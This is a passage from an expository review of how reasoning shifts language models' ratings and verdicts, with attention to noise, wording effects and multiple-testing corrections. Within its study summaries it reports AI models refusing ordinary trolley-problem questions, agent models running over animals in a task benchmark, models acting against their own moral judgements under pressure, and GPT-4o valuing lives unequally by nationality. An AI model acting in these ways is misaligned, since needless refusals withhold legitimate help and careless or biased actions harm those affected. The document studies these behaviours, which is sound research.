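If the model puts all its probability on one number after each chain in the worked example, the variance within each chain is 0. The final numbers still differ between chains, with a variance of 0.96, so the reasoned scores vary slightly more overall than the immediate scores, whose variance was 0.85. Someone who looked at the probabilities after only one chain would miss this variation and could wrongly conclude that reasoning had removed the uncertainty.

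### How well scores repeat

This may help explain why reasoning models can score the same item inconsistently even though reasoning narrows each distribution. In 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini rated 900 essays by learners of English in 20 separate sessions. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between essays rather than between sessions. It was about 0.7 for the reasoning models and about 0.95 for GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason before it replies.

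Averaging several sessions makes up for poor repeat agreement. If one session has an agreement of r, the average of k sessions has an agreement of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). By this formula, a model with an agreement of 0.7 needs about eight sessions to match a single GPT-4o mini session, which has an agreement of 0.95.

The gap between 0.7 and 0.95 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models were different and GPT-4o mini ran at temperature 0 while the reasoning models ran at their default settings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which repeated each rating 50 times for answers to 29 questions, GPT-4o mini reached only 0.58 and GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.77. Across both models, nearly 45% of the variation in scores arose between repeats of the same question, so a single 8 for one answer and a single 9 for another don't show that the second is better.

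Sampling seems to cause much of this variation. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese and 1,400 English essays at least three times each at a temperature of 0.7, and attributes most of the variation between repeats to temperature. Setting the temperature to 0 would keep that variation out of the data, but the experimenter would then have only one chain of reasoning per event and wouldn't know what scores other chains would have reached.

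An intraclass correlation also depends on which events the experimenter chose. If the variance between repeats is 1, a mix of disasters and triumphs whose ratings have a variance of 9 gives a correlation of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. A set of similar events whose ratings have a variance of 1 gives only 0.5, although the model is just as noisy. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a common reliability statistic was 0.52 and would have been 0.52 even for a scorer that made no errors. It is therefore safer to report the noise in points on the rating scale.

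Reasoning can make answers more repeatable when there is a right answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measured how often models succeeded on all four attempts at tasks that are easy for people. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so on 8.0% of the task families with no reasoning and on 44.7% with high reasoning effort. Ratings of how good an event is may have no right answer to converge on.

Consistent scores can still be poor. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same rating more often than Qwen2.5 7B did (97.3% against 92.3%), but agreed less with human ratings. Sunkavalli's judges differed in severity by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same Portuguese essays. Averaging more replies from a harsh judge makes its score more precise but does not correct the harshness.

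### Statistics for many events

When there are many events, the experimenter calculates the shift for each one and then summarizes the shifts. No single summary is enough, as a small example shows.

| Event | Immediate score | Reasoned score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The mean shift is the average of the signed shifts. Here it is 0, so someone who reported only this number would conclude that reasoning had no effect.

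The mean absolute shift is the average size of the shifts, ignoring their signs. In this example it is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, so the scores did change.

Rank correlation measures how similarly the two sets of scores order the events, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Here it is 1 because the order is unchanged, with D still rated best and A worst. An experimenter who only wants to rank the events could use either set of scores.

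The verdict-flip rate is the share of events whose scores cross a cutoff. If a score above 5 counts as "good", no verdict flips, but with a cutoff of 7.5, event D's verdict flips and the rate is 25%. Because the rate depends so heavily on the cutoff, the experimenter should choose the cutoff before seeing the scores.

What happened in this example is that the scores moved towards the middle. The best-fitting straight line is

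reasoned score = 1.75 + 0.65 × immediate score

A slope of 0.65 means that two events whose immediate scores differ by one point have reasoned scores that differ by 0.65 points on average. The full range shrinks from 6 points to 4.

But noise alone can produce a slope below 1. An event that gets an unusually high score by chance the first time tends to get a lower one the second time, whether or not the model reasons. If single scores have a repeat agreement of 0.7, a line fitted between two runs of the same condition will have a slope of about 0.7. The experimenter can distinguish noise from real compression by comparing the spread of scores across events, which compression reduces and noise leaves unchanged. In the example, the standard deviation across events falls from 2.24 to 1.46, so the compression is real, provided the scores are averages over enough replies.

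The noise floor is how much the score varies when the experimenter asks the same question again in the same way. It matters most for the mean absolute shift, because random increases and decreases cancel out in the mean shift but add up when their signs are ignored. For the event with immediate probabilities of 0.45 for a score of 6, 0.15 for 7 and 0.40 for 8, two immediate replies differ by 0.98 of a point on average, while an immediate and a reasoned reply differ by 1.01. Nearly all of this mean absolute shift of about one point would therefore be there without any reasoning.

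The same is true of verdicts. If a score of 7 or more counts as "good" for this event, an immediate reply and a reasoned reply will give different verdicts about 49% of the time, and so will two immediate replies. The 0.75 in the table would also mean little if each score came from a single reply, when single replies vary this much.

### When wording passes for a change of judgement

Noise can cause false shifts in the scores, and so can the form of the question. A model may favor a particular answer word or the option in a particular position, and reasoning may weaken that bias without changing the model's assessment of the event.

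In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these influences in 1.35 million replies from ten models to 20 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma was a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping the rule. Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed the same course. The two prompts differed only in the verb.

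The bias toward "yes" or "no" equals the share of "yes" replies to the "approve" question plus the share of "yes" replies to the "oppose" question, minus 1. It is 0 for a model that opposes exactly what it doesn't approve of, and −1 for a model that always replies "no".

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied "no" to almost everything when the prompt offered "yes or no", which gave a result of −0.91. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to a tendency to choose the last option. By these figures, the result would be about −0.48 if the prompt offered "no or yes" instead. The exact sizes are uncertain because many replies weren't in the required form and Huang could use fewer than half of the planned question sets.

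With reasoning on, the result was −0.22. If the model favoured the two courses equally overall, its rate of "yes" replies would have risen from about 5% to 39% on both questions. An experimenter who asked only the "approve" question would conclude that reasoning had made the model far more approving, when the change mostly reflected a weaker habit of saying "no". Asking only the "oppose" question would lead to the opposite conclusion for the same reason.

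Researchers usually guard against order effects by balancing the order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), for instance, asked models which of two situations was morally worse and showed every pair in both orders. Balancing is worthwhile, but Huang found a bias that it doesn't remove. GPT-5.6 Luna with no reasoning had a yes-no result of only −0.08, which suggests little bias. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter meant which, the model preferred to affirm whatever the question asked, measured at +0.42 on a scale from −1 to +1.

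At high reasoning effort, this pull fell to +0.22, while the ordinary yes-no result stayed almost the same at −0.09. Someone who tracked only the ordinary result would have reported that reasoning had no effect. The +0.42 also depended on how the question was reworded. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, it shrank to +0.13, no longer clearly different from zero.

Numerical ratings avoid the words "yes" and "no". Huang also asked how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 versions of the question that differed in scale, wording and direction, and rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. A model's stance on a dilemma is its average rating of the rule-breaking course minus its average rating of the other, so it runs from −1 to +1. These ratings are direct evidence about shifts because the same models rated the same events with reasoning off and on. But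 because a stance is the difference between two ratings, it can't show whether reasoning raised or lowered both.

The table compares each of five models with reasoning off and at its highest tested setting, on the 18 dilemmas that all five answered. The mean absolute shifts and changes of sign are calculated from the stances Huang lists for each dilemma.

| Model | Mean shift in stance (95% interval) | Mean absolute shift | Standard deviation across dilemmas | Stances that changed sign |
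|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.003 (−0.07 to +0.08) | 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.37 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.039 (−0.10 to +0.02) | 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.100 (+0.01 to +0.19) | 0.18 | 0.55 → 0.62 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.191 (+0.03 to +0.36) | 0.29 | 0.45 → 0.52 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.185 (+0.11 to +0.27) | 0.20 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 4 |

Haiku 4.5 shows much the same pattern as the four invented events. Its mean shift is almost exactly zero, but 17 of its 18 stances moved towards the middle and none changed sign. Each stance is based on nearly 100 ratings in each condition, so chance variation between replies is unlikely to explain the pattern.

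The three GPT models moved towards the rule-breaking course on average, and their stances spread further apart. Compression is therefore not a general effect of reasoning. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which had models predict individual people's survey answers, also found more spread with reasoning on. The variance of Gemma 4's predictions rose from 83% to 93% of the variance of the real answers.

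The measured change can depend heavily on the form of the question. When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned, its yes-no result moved by about 0.7, while its mean stance moved by 0.04, with an interval that includes zero. Numerical ratings are also affected by wording. For the typical model, about 90% of the variation between equivalent versions of the rating question came from the version and 10% from random variation between repeats. Repeating a single wording 100 times would therefore give a very precise score for that wording but miss most of the uncertainty.

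Using the same wording in both conditions helps, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of wording, because reasoning can change how strongly a model reacts to it. When Haiku 4.5 reasoned, the variation in its scores between wordings fell by nearly half. A shift measured with only one wording may therefore arise partly because that wording influences the reasoned scores less.

### A procedure for comparing the scores

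An experimenter can guard against most of these problems with a fairly simple routine:

1. Before collecting any scores, choose the events, the main statistic and any cutoff for verdicts. Write several neutral versions of the question, including some in which a high number means "bad".
2. Ask every version several times in both conditions, in separate conversations, at the same temperature if the provider allows it. Alternate between the conditions so that a change in the service affects both.
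3. Record how much the model actually reasoned.
4. For each event, average the replies in each condition and subtract the immediate average from the reasoned one.
5. Calculate the same statistics between two sets of replies from the same condition. This gives the noise floor.
6. Put an interval on the mean shift, and correct for the number of tests.

Alternating the conditions matters even when the model's name stays the same, because its results can still change over time. Huang sent matching prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026. With reasoning off, one measure of the model's sensitivity to answer order roughly halved between the two months, while a measure of its yes-no bias stayed the same to three decimal places.

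The amount of reasoning also needs checking, because a setting doesn't guarantee how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its replies, and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. Comparing "off" with "low" for these models therefore mostly compares immediate scores with immediate scores, so a shift near zero doesn't show whether reasoning changes the scores.

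The noise floor must use averages of the same size as those used to measure the shift. If each reasoned and immediate score is an average of ten replies, the floor should compare ten immediate replies with ten other immediate replies, and likewise for reasoned ones. Comparing single replies would set the floor too high and could hide a real shift. The experimenter needs a floor for each condition, because one may be much noisier than the other. Models also differ widely in how consistently they answer. When Huang repeated identical forced-choice questions days or weeks later, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%. A verdict-flip rate of 14% would therefore be well above the noise for Sonnet 4.5 but about the same as the noise for Luna.

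Suppose the shifts for 50 events, rated on a 0 to 100 scale, have a mean of +4 and a standard deviation of 12. The standard error is 12 / √50, or about 1.7, so the 95% interval for the mean shift runs from about +0.6 to +7.4. The events must be the unit of analysis. If the experimenter asked about each event 20 times in each condition, there are 2,000 replies but still only 50 events, and more replies about those events can't show how reasoning affects other events.

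For the same reason, Huang's intervals rest on at most 18 dilemmas, despite the 1.35 million replies. Huang calculated them with a bootstrap, which redraws the dilemmas at random many times and measures how much the result changes. In a simulation with so few dilemmas, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. An interval that barely excludes zero, such as the one for GPT-5.5 in the table, is therefore weak evidence.

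A study of shifts can easily involve several models, scales and kinds of event, so correction for multiple tests matters. If an experimenter runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and reasoning has no effect in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Holm's method corrects for this by ordering the p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect) from smallest to largest. With five tests, the smallest must be at or below 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, the next at or below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and so on until one fails.

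Another method, which Sunkavalli used to compare versions of the same model, is to flip the signs of the shifts at random. If reasoning makes no difference, a shift of +3 for an event was just as likely to have been −3. The experimenter flips the signs thousands of times and records the largest mean shift among all the models each time. An observed mean shift counts only if it is larger than nearly all of these chance results.

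Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models with reasoning off and on. On the 21 scenarios that divided the models most, a measure of their agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23 when they reasoned. After the correction, the study treats this rise as only suggestive.

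## Effects on judgements of how good or acceptable events are

At least two studies have asked the same model for both an immediate and a reasoned rating of the same event. In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, reasoning made three GPT models more favourable to breaking a moral rule for the greater good but barely changed the average stance of two Claude models. A second study, of patients who need the same scarce treatment, found a more regular shift. Most of the remaining evidence comes from yes-or-no verdicts and forced choices between two options.

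### Ratings of responsibility

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models about two patients who needed a kidney. Patient A received it because Patient B smoked, drank heavily, abused drugs or ate badly. The models rated whether B was responsible for the habit, for the kidney failure and for not getting the transplant, from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Seven models answered the same prompts with reasoning mode off and on, and their replies contained only the ratings.

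| B's responsibility for | Mean shift | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The habit | +0.11 | 0.469 |
| The kidney failure | +0.36 | 0.047 |
| Missing out on the transplant | +0.56 | 0.016 |

A shift of +0.56 would be 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about the same as the invented shift for the library closure. Each model's average in each mode combines 80 replies, so random variation between replies is unlikely to explain a change of that size. Ratings of the habit had little room to rise because they already averaged about 4.4.

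With only seven models, the smallest p-value this test can give is 0.016, which requires all seven models' scores to change in the same direction. After Holm's correction for three tests, the transplant result remains significant, but only narrowly, and the kidney-failure result is not significant.

The size of the shift varied a lot between models. Scores rose by more than 0.7 points on average across the three questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Gemini model still did minimal reasoning when reasoning was set to "off", which may have hidden part of the effect.

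A second set of scenarios came closer than the responsibility ratings to measuring how good or acceptable an event is. The model rated, from 1 to 7, how far it agreed that it would be unfair for the doctor to decide on the basis of B's habit. Reasoning changed these ratings less systematically, so the evidence of a regular shift is clearer for blame than for the acceptability of the event itself.

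Each session put many scenarios into one conversation, so a model could see its earlier answers. When Hosseini and colleagues instead asked each question in a separate conversation, the average rating fell by 0.39 points for the habit and 0.21 for the kidney failure, and rose by 0.15 for the transplant. These averages combine models with and without reasoning, so they don't show whether reasoning would shift ratings by the same amount in separate conversations.

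Reasoning brought the ratings closer to people's. On the transplant question, people's average rating was 3.56, while the models' was 3.55 with reasoning and 3.23 without (the two groups of configurations include partly different models). But when the models had to decide who should get the kidney, reasoning moved them further from people. About 68% of people chose Patient A, whereas the models usually chose to decide at random (88.0% of the time with reasoning and 81.5% without). Most of that difference came from two models. With reasoning, the rate of choosing Patient A fell from 32.8% to 1.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 58.9% to 46.1% for GPT-5.4 mini.

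From the ratings alone, one might have predicted the opposite, since a model that holds B more responsible would seem more likely to favour A. A shift in a rating is therefore a poor guide to how reasoning will change a related decision.

Other studies collect only immediate scores or only reasoned ones. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) collected bare numbers from 0 to 100 for the wrongness of ten acts. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) collected acceptability scores from 1 to 7, each given after a detailed argument. The difference between the two studies' scores would not measure the effect of reasoning, because their models, events and scales also differ.

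In the wrongness study, some immediate replies included prose despite the instruction to give only a number, and the ratings in those replies were systematically lower. If an experimenter's program discards those replies, the immediate average will be too high, and the reasoned scores could look lower even if reasoning had no effect.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

A rating can change without changing the verdict, and verdicts seem fairly stable. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off and on. The scenarios included 15 trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one, 25 scenarios about values such as fairness and loyalty, and 10 current disputes, such as gene editing. Another 20 formed pairs, each describing one situation in different words. The last 30 formed sets of three that differed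 only in the people involved, for example in their age or nationality.

Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and the majority judgement counted as its verdict. Every reply also named an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism (judging acts by their total consequences) or deontology (judging them by duties and rights).

| Model | Verdicts that flipped | Frameworks that changed | Mean reasoning tokens |
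|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

The amount of reasoning differed between models by a factor of 80, although Madur chose settings that the providers described as light. Claude's 33 tokens are only a sentence or two, so its 1% flip rate doesn't show what a full paragraph of reasons would do. The amount of reasoning can't explain all the differences in flip rate, because Gemini reasoned six times as much as GPT-5.5 but flipped less often.

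When a model judged the 100 scenarios three times in the same mode, its verdicts disagreed on between 0 and 7 of them. If a model's verdicts on an unstable scenario split two to one in the long run, two majority votes of three would disagree about 38% of the time. Seven such scenarios would produce two or three flips without any change of setting. Repetition alone could therefore easily explain a flip rate of 1%, but probably not rates of 8% and 9%.

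Even the higher rates need some caution because DeepSeek and Qwen ran at temperature 0, so their three replies were nearly identical. Their reasoned verdicts may depend on one line of argument that a different run would not have followed.

The "instant" replies also included some reasoning, because the prompt asked for two or three sentences of it after the verdict. Both modes used the same prompt, so this probably affects the flip rates less than the differences in the amount of reasoning do.

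Madur had no correct answers to compare with the verdicts, but *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used four collections of moral questions with accepted labels. It compared immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning, and found that the benefit of reasoning varied between model families. Accuracy here means agreement with whoever labelled the questions, so even a clear gain would not settle a dispute between ethical views.

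The effects of a question's wording can also be mistaken for effects of reasoning. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it replies, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the comparison with four models and several versions of each question. This evidence is less direct than Madur's because the reasoning and non-reasoning answers come from different models.

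GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answer without reasoning, but both could reach the utilitarian answer to the standard trolley problem. The original question was "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o mini said yes every time. GPT-4o said yes only 14% of the time, mainly because it refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies. When Himmelreich described the situation in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, GPT-4o said yes 99% to 100% of the time.

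The footbridge dilemma is whether to push a person to their death to save five others. The table shows the share of answers in favour of pushing.

| Model | Original question | "No" offered before "yes" | Full description | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini (no reasoning) | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
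| o3 (reasoning) | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

When the prompt described the scenario in full, only the reasoning models favoured pushing, which supports part of the original report. But the highest figure in the table comes from a model without reasoning, when asked about permissibility. With the original question, o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time, so its 2% is weak evidence of how it views the act. Anyone comparing verdicts should count refusals separately, because reasoning could change how often a model refuses without changing which answer it favours.

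Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the original trolley question fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same prompt and model version. That 16-point drop is larger than any of the flip rates in Madur's study.

### Choices between possible events

Forced choices can also yield numerical scores, but only through a statistical model. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of possible events, drawn from a set of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot". The prompt presented the two options as observations about the world and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The model had to reply with only A or B, so these were immediate answers.

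The researchers assumed that each event x has a utility, or degree of value to the model, that varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the result is Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

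The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks option A counts as indifferent. The fitted means are a kind of score for how good each event is, although the model never writes them down.

An exchange rate turns these utilities into a trade-off, such as how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. For each group of people, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

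utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 1 for two groups and their values of b differ by 1.8. Saving one person from the favoured group then has the same utility as saving about six from the other, because e^1.8 is about 6. A one-to-one rate would mean that the model valued the groups equally. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

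A critic who reran the experiments with the published code objected that the models might be comparing two pieces of news about events outside their control, rather than choosing between alternatives. In one test, GPT-4o mini had a 68% chance of preferring $30 to saving a stranger from a terminal illness, but it almost always chose to save the stranger when the order of the options was reversed. In explaining its choice of the money, the model cited the practical benefit and showed no sign of recognizing that taking the money would leave the stranger to die, though an explanation written after a choice may not reveal what produced it.

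An unequal rating can make sense if the model judges the events as news. A report that someone in the United States has been saved from malaria describes a good event, but it also suggests that malaria is spreading somewhere it had been rare. A model could therefore prefer similar news from Nigeria without valuing a Nigerian life more than an American one.

To test this, the critic rewrote each option to include what would happen to both groups. In the new option A, for example, 600 Christians would be saved and 500 Muslims would die, and option B was the reverse. GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about 6.2 to 1.7 American lives for one Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives for one atheist life.

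Mazeika replied that the team meant the models to judge the states of the world that each piece of news implied, compared with a baseline. Spelling out the alternatives changes the states being described, so the utilities needn't be identical. Mazeika agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this, but argued that prompts about people "who would otherwise die" already imply a choice between the groups. Mazeika also thought the malaria example didn't apply, because the prompts said "terminal illness", which occurs everywhere, and said the odd single choice about the $30 hadn't distorted the results, because sums of money ended up near the bottom of the fitted rankings. The critic answered that the published code appeared to use a version of the prompt without the phrase "who would otherwise die".

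The measurement defended in the reply is legitimate, since people also judge news by what it implies. But the rate falls from 6.2 to 1.7 when the alternatives are explicit, so it is not a stable measure of how much the model values a life. The ranking of the countries seems more robust than the size of the gaps, because the order stayed the same in the critic's test, with Nigeria first and the United States last.

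In the same discussion, Mazeika said that letting models reason brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, which would be a large effect on the relative value of events. Mazeika compared the results without and with reasoning to System 1 and System 2 values, and said that how highly a model rates an event may depend on how much computation it can spend on the question. However, Mazeika gave no figures, and said that results would be added to the paper.

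The dispute over wording suggests at least two explanations for such an effect. Reasoning may change the model's judgement by leading it to apply a principle that all lives count equally. Or it may lead the model to answer a different question, by reading the original as a choice between saving one group and saving the other. Rewording the question lowered the rate from 6.2 to 1.7 even without reasoning. An experimenter could separate these explanations by testing both wordings with and without reasoning. If reasoning changes the rates only under the original wording, it probably changed how the models read that wording.

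The effect of reasoning can also depend on the instructions. *HarvestBench* (2026) tested whether models acting as agents would give something up to avoid driving over and killing animals. When the prompt included a moral instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 killed 4.5% of the animals with reasoning on and 94.3% with it off. For GPT-5 mini, the rates were 5.4% and 60.9%. Without the instruction, the models killed more than 90% of the animals even with reasoning on, and turning it off added at most 8 percentage points.

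Reasoning alone therefore did little for the animals. It seems to have mattered because it helped the models apply the instruction. Similarly, the order of score and reasons made less difference to GPT models' dialogue ratings once the researchers removed the scoring rules. However, changing the amount of reasoning made no difference to Claude Opus 4.8. For the library closure, a prompt that tells the model to consider children's needs might likewise produce a larger shift from the immediate to the reasoned score than a neutral prompt, because the reasoned score would reflect the instruction more fully.

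*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) also tested whether the extra text itself was responsible. It studied models that, under pressure, chose acts that went against their own moral judgements. Thinking about what was at stake moved their choices back towards those judgements more than a non-moral task of the same length did. For one of the models, OLMo-3, merely naming the relevant moral rule produced about a third of the effect. Most of that model's reasoning was cut off at 512 tokens, so its figures describe unfinished reasoning. The experiments measured actions rather than ratings, but a non-moral task of equal length would be a useful control for ratings too.

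### Consistency between judgements

Reasoning could make a model's judgements more consistent without moving them in any particular direction. Madur's study measured this in several ways. Over all 100 scenarios, the models' judgements agreed with each other about equally in both modes, with a score of 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

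Madur then looked separately at the 21 scenarios on which the five models' instant verdicts weren't unanimous. They included the footbridge dilemma, the desecration of a flag, and a choice between AI safety and winning a race to build more capable AI. On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed with reasoning off and 6.7 with it on. Agreement rose on 10 of the scenarios, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 7. The p-value of 0.026 is not significant after correction for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study.

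The way the 21 scenarios were selected is another reason to doubt this result. Madur chose them because the models had disagreed about them in instant mode. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so a second set of instant verdicts would probably have shown more agreement too. For the same reason, agreement should fall on the 79 scenarios where all the models had agreed, and it did, with one model disagreeing with the others on four of them.

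When one of five models dissents, the number of agreeing pairs falls from ten to six. The four new splits therefore removed 16 agreeing pairs, while the disputed scenarios gained about 27. Over all 100 scenarios, the share of pairs that agreed rose only from about 90% to 91%. A better test would choose the disputed scenarios from one set of instant verdicts and measure the change from a second set.

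Madur also checked whether verdicts depended on who was involved. With reasoning off, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten sets, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen did so in two. With reasoning on, each of these three models was inconsistent in only one. Claude and Gemini were each inconsistent in one set in both modes. The three models that improved did so by only one or two sets each, which is weak evidence of a general effect.

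Greater consistency isn't always an improvement. In one set of cases, a parent steals food for their children. When answering immediately, DeepSeek excused an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days and a worker whose pay was late, but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. The measure counts this as inconsistent, although many people would consider need a good reason to treat the cases differently.

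In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a test in which an inconsistency is harder to excuse. They took events from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. A ladder for the library closure might run from a closure with no replacement service, through one with a van that lends books, to one with a full temporary library next door. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another model.

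They then had each model choose between every step and 30 unrelated events, 20 times per pair, with each option first in half of the trials. If a model's preferences are consistent, a better version of the event should win at least as often as a worse one against the same rival. Suppose the seven versions win the following shares of their trials, from worst to best:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

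This curve passes because it never falls. If the fifth share were 0.45 instead of 0.65, the curve would fail, because the model would choose the fourth version more often than the better fifth one. A drop of one trial in 20 is enough to fail. The researchers called the share of curves that pass "strict monotonicity". They also tested whether each curve showed a statistically significant trend across the seven steps.

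| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off → on | Curves with a significant trend, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

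Reasoning made the preferences of the three GPT-5.4 models much more consistent, and the smallest was more consistent with reasoning than the largest was without it. Opus 4.6 and Nemotron improved slightly, while GLM-4.5 became less consistent. Five of the six models improved, but three of those five are GPT-5.4 models, so it is too early to say that reasoning generally makes preferences more consistent.

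Another reason for caution is that a flat curve also passes, because it never falls. If a model rejects all seven versions of an event in every trial, its shares are all zero and count as perfectly consistent. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat. For all six models, fewer curves showed a significant trend with reasoning on (right-hand column), so part of the improvement may come from more one-sided choices, in which the differences between versions matter less. Knowing the share of flat curves would help to settle this.

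The prompt changed along with the reasoning setting. The prompt instructed the model to reply with only "A" or "B" when reasoning was off, and to take its time, reason through the question and then answer when reasoning was on. The gains are therefore the combined effect of the new instruction and the reasoning setting. They are just as useful to someone who wants more consistent answers, but it's unclear how much the setting alone would achieve.

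With reasoning off, the models did much better when choosing between two steps of the same ladder, and all six picked the better version at least 95% of the time. The inconsistencies appeared when they compared each version with something unrelated. For example, a model may pick a closure with a lending van over one without, yet rank the two inconsistently against a later bus service. If an evaluation only needs to order similar events, asking the model to compare them directly may help more than asking for reasons.

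The gains also varied by subject. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's pass rate on ladders about life and species rose from 56% to 90%, but on religion it rose only from 7% to 10%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model use values it already has but doesn't create order where there was none. The religion result is weak support for this, because the category had only one ladder, with 30 curves, and the rise means that one more curve passed.

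### Changes in the stated grounds

In Madur's study, every model changed the framework it named as the reason for its verdict more often than it changed the verdict. The framework changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Some difference is expected, because a reply could name any of six frameworks but give only one of two verdicts. Frameworks also varied more than verdicts on repetition, differing among the three replies on 4 to 22 scenarios per model and mode. By the rough calculation used for verdicts, 22 unstable scenarios could produce about eight changes by chance.

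The changes had no common direction. The share of DeepSeek's replies that named utilitarian ethics rose from 43% to 48%, while the deontological share barely changed. GPT-5.5 named both frameworks more often and other frameworks less often, and the remaining three models stayed about the same. No individual model's changes were statistically significant.

The label may also fit the model's reasoning poorly. Madur searched the reasoning text for words typical of each framework, such as "greatest good" or "categorical imperative", and checked whether the framework whose words appeared most often matched the label. It did in 90% to 92% of cases for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. Claude's figure is based on only 25 replies, because the rest contained none of the words. For these reasons, a change of label is weak evidence that the model weighed the scenario differently.

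*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) asked models to choose between two groups of people in 640 scenarios, then used another model to identify the moral principles in their reasons instead of relying on labels. Reasoning models appealed to consequences more often than the most similar models without reasoning. But these were different models, so differences in their training could explain the result.

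In the kidney study, Hosseini and colleagues collected 450 allocation decisions with written reasoning from five models. In 279 of them, the model rated Patient B as highly responsible but still chose a random draw. In 97% of those cases, the reasoning acknowledged B's responsibility and then cited fairness or equal treatment. This may explain how reasoning can raise ratings of responsibility without making models favour Patient A. However, the researchers sorted the reasons mainly by keyword, and a model that chooses a random draw is very likely to mention fairness whatever led it to that choice. They also had no reasons from the immediate condition for comparison, so the result shows which grounds models give when they reason, but not whether reasoning changed those grounds.

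## Effects on judgements of how likely events are

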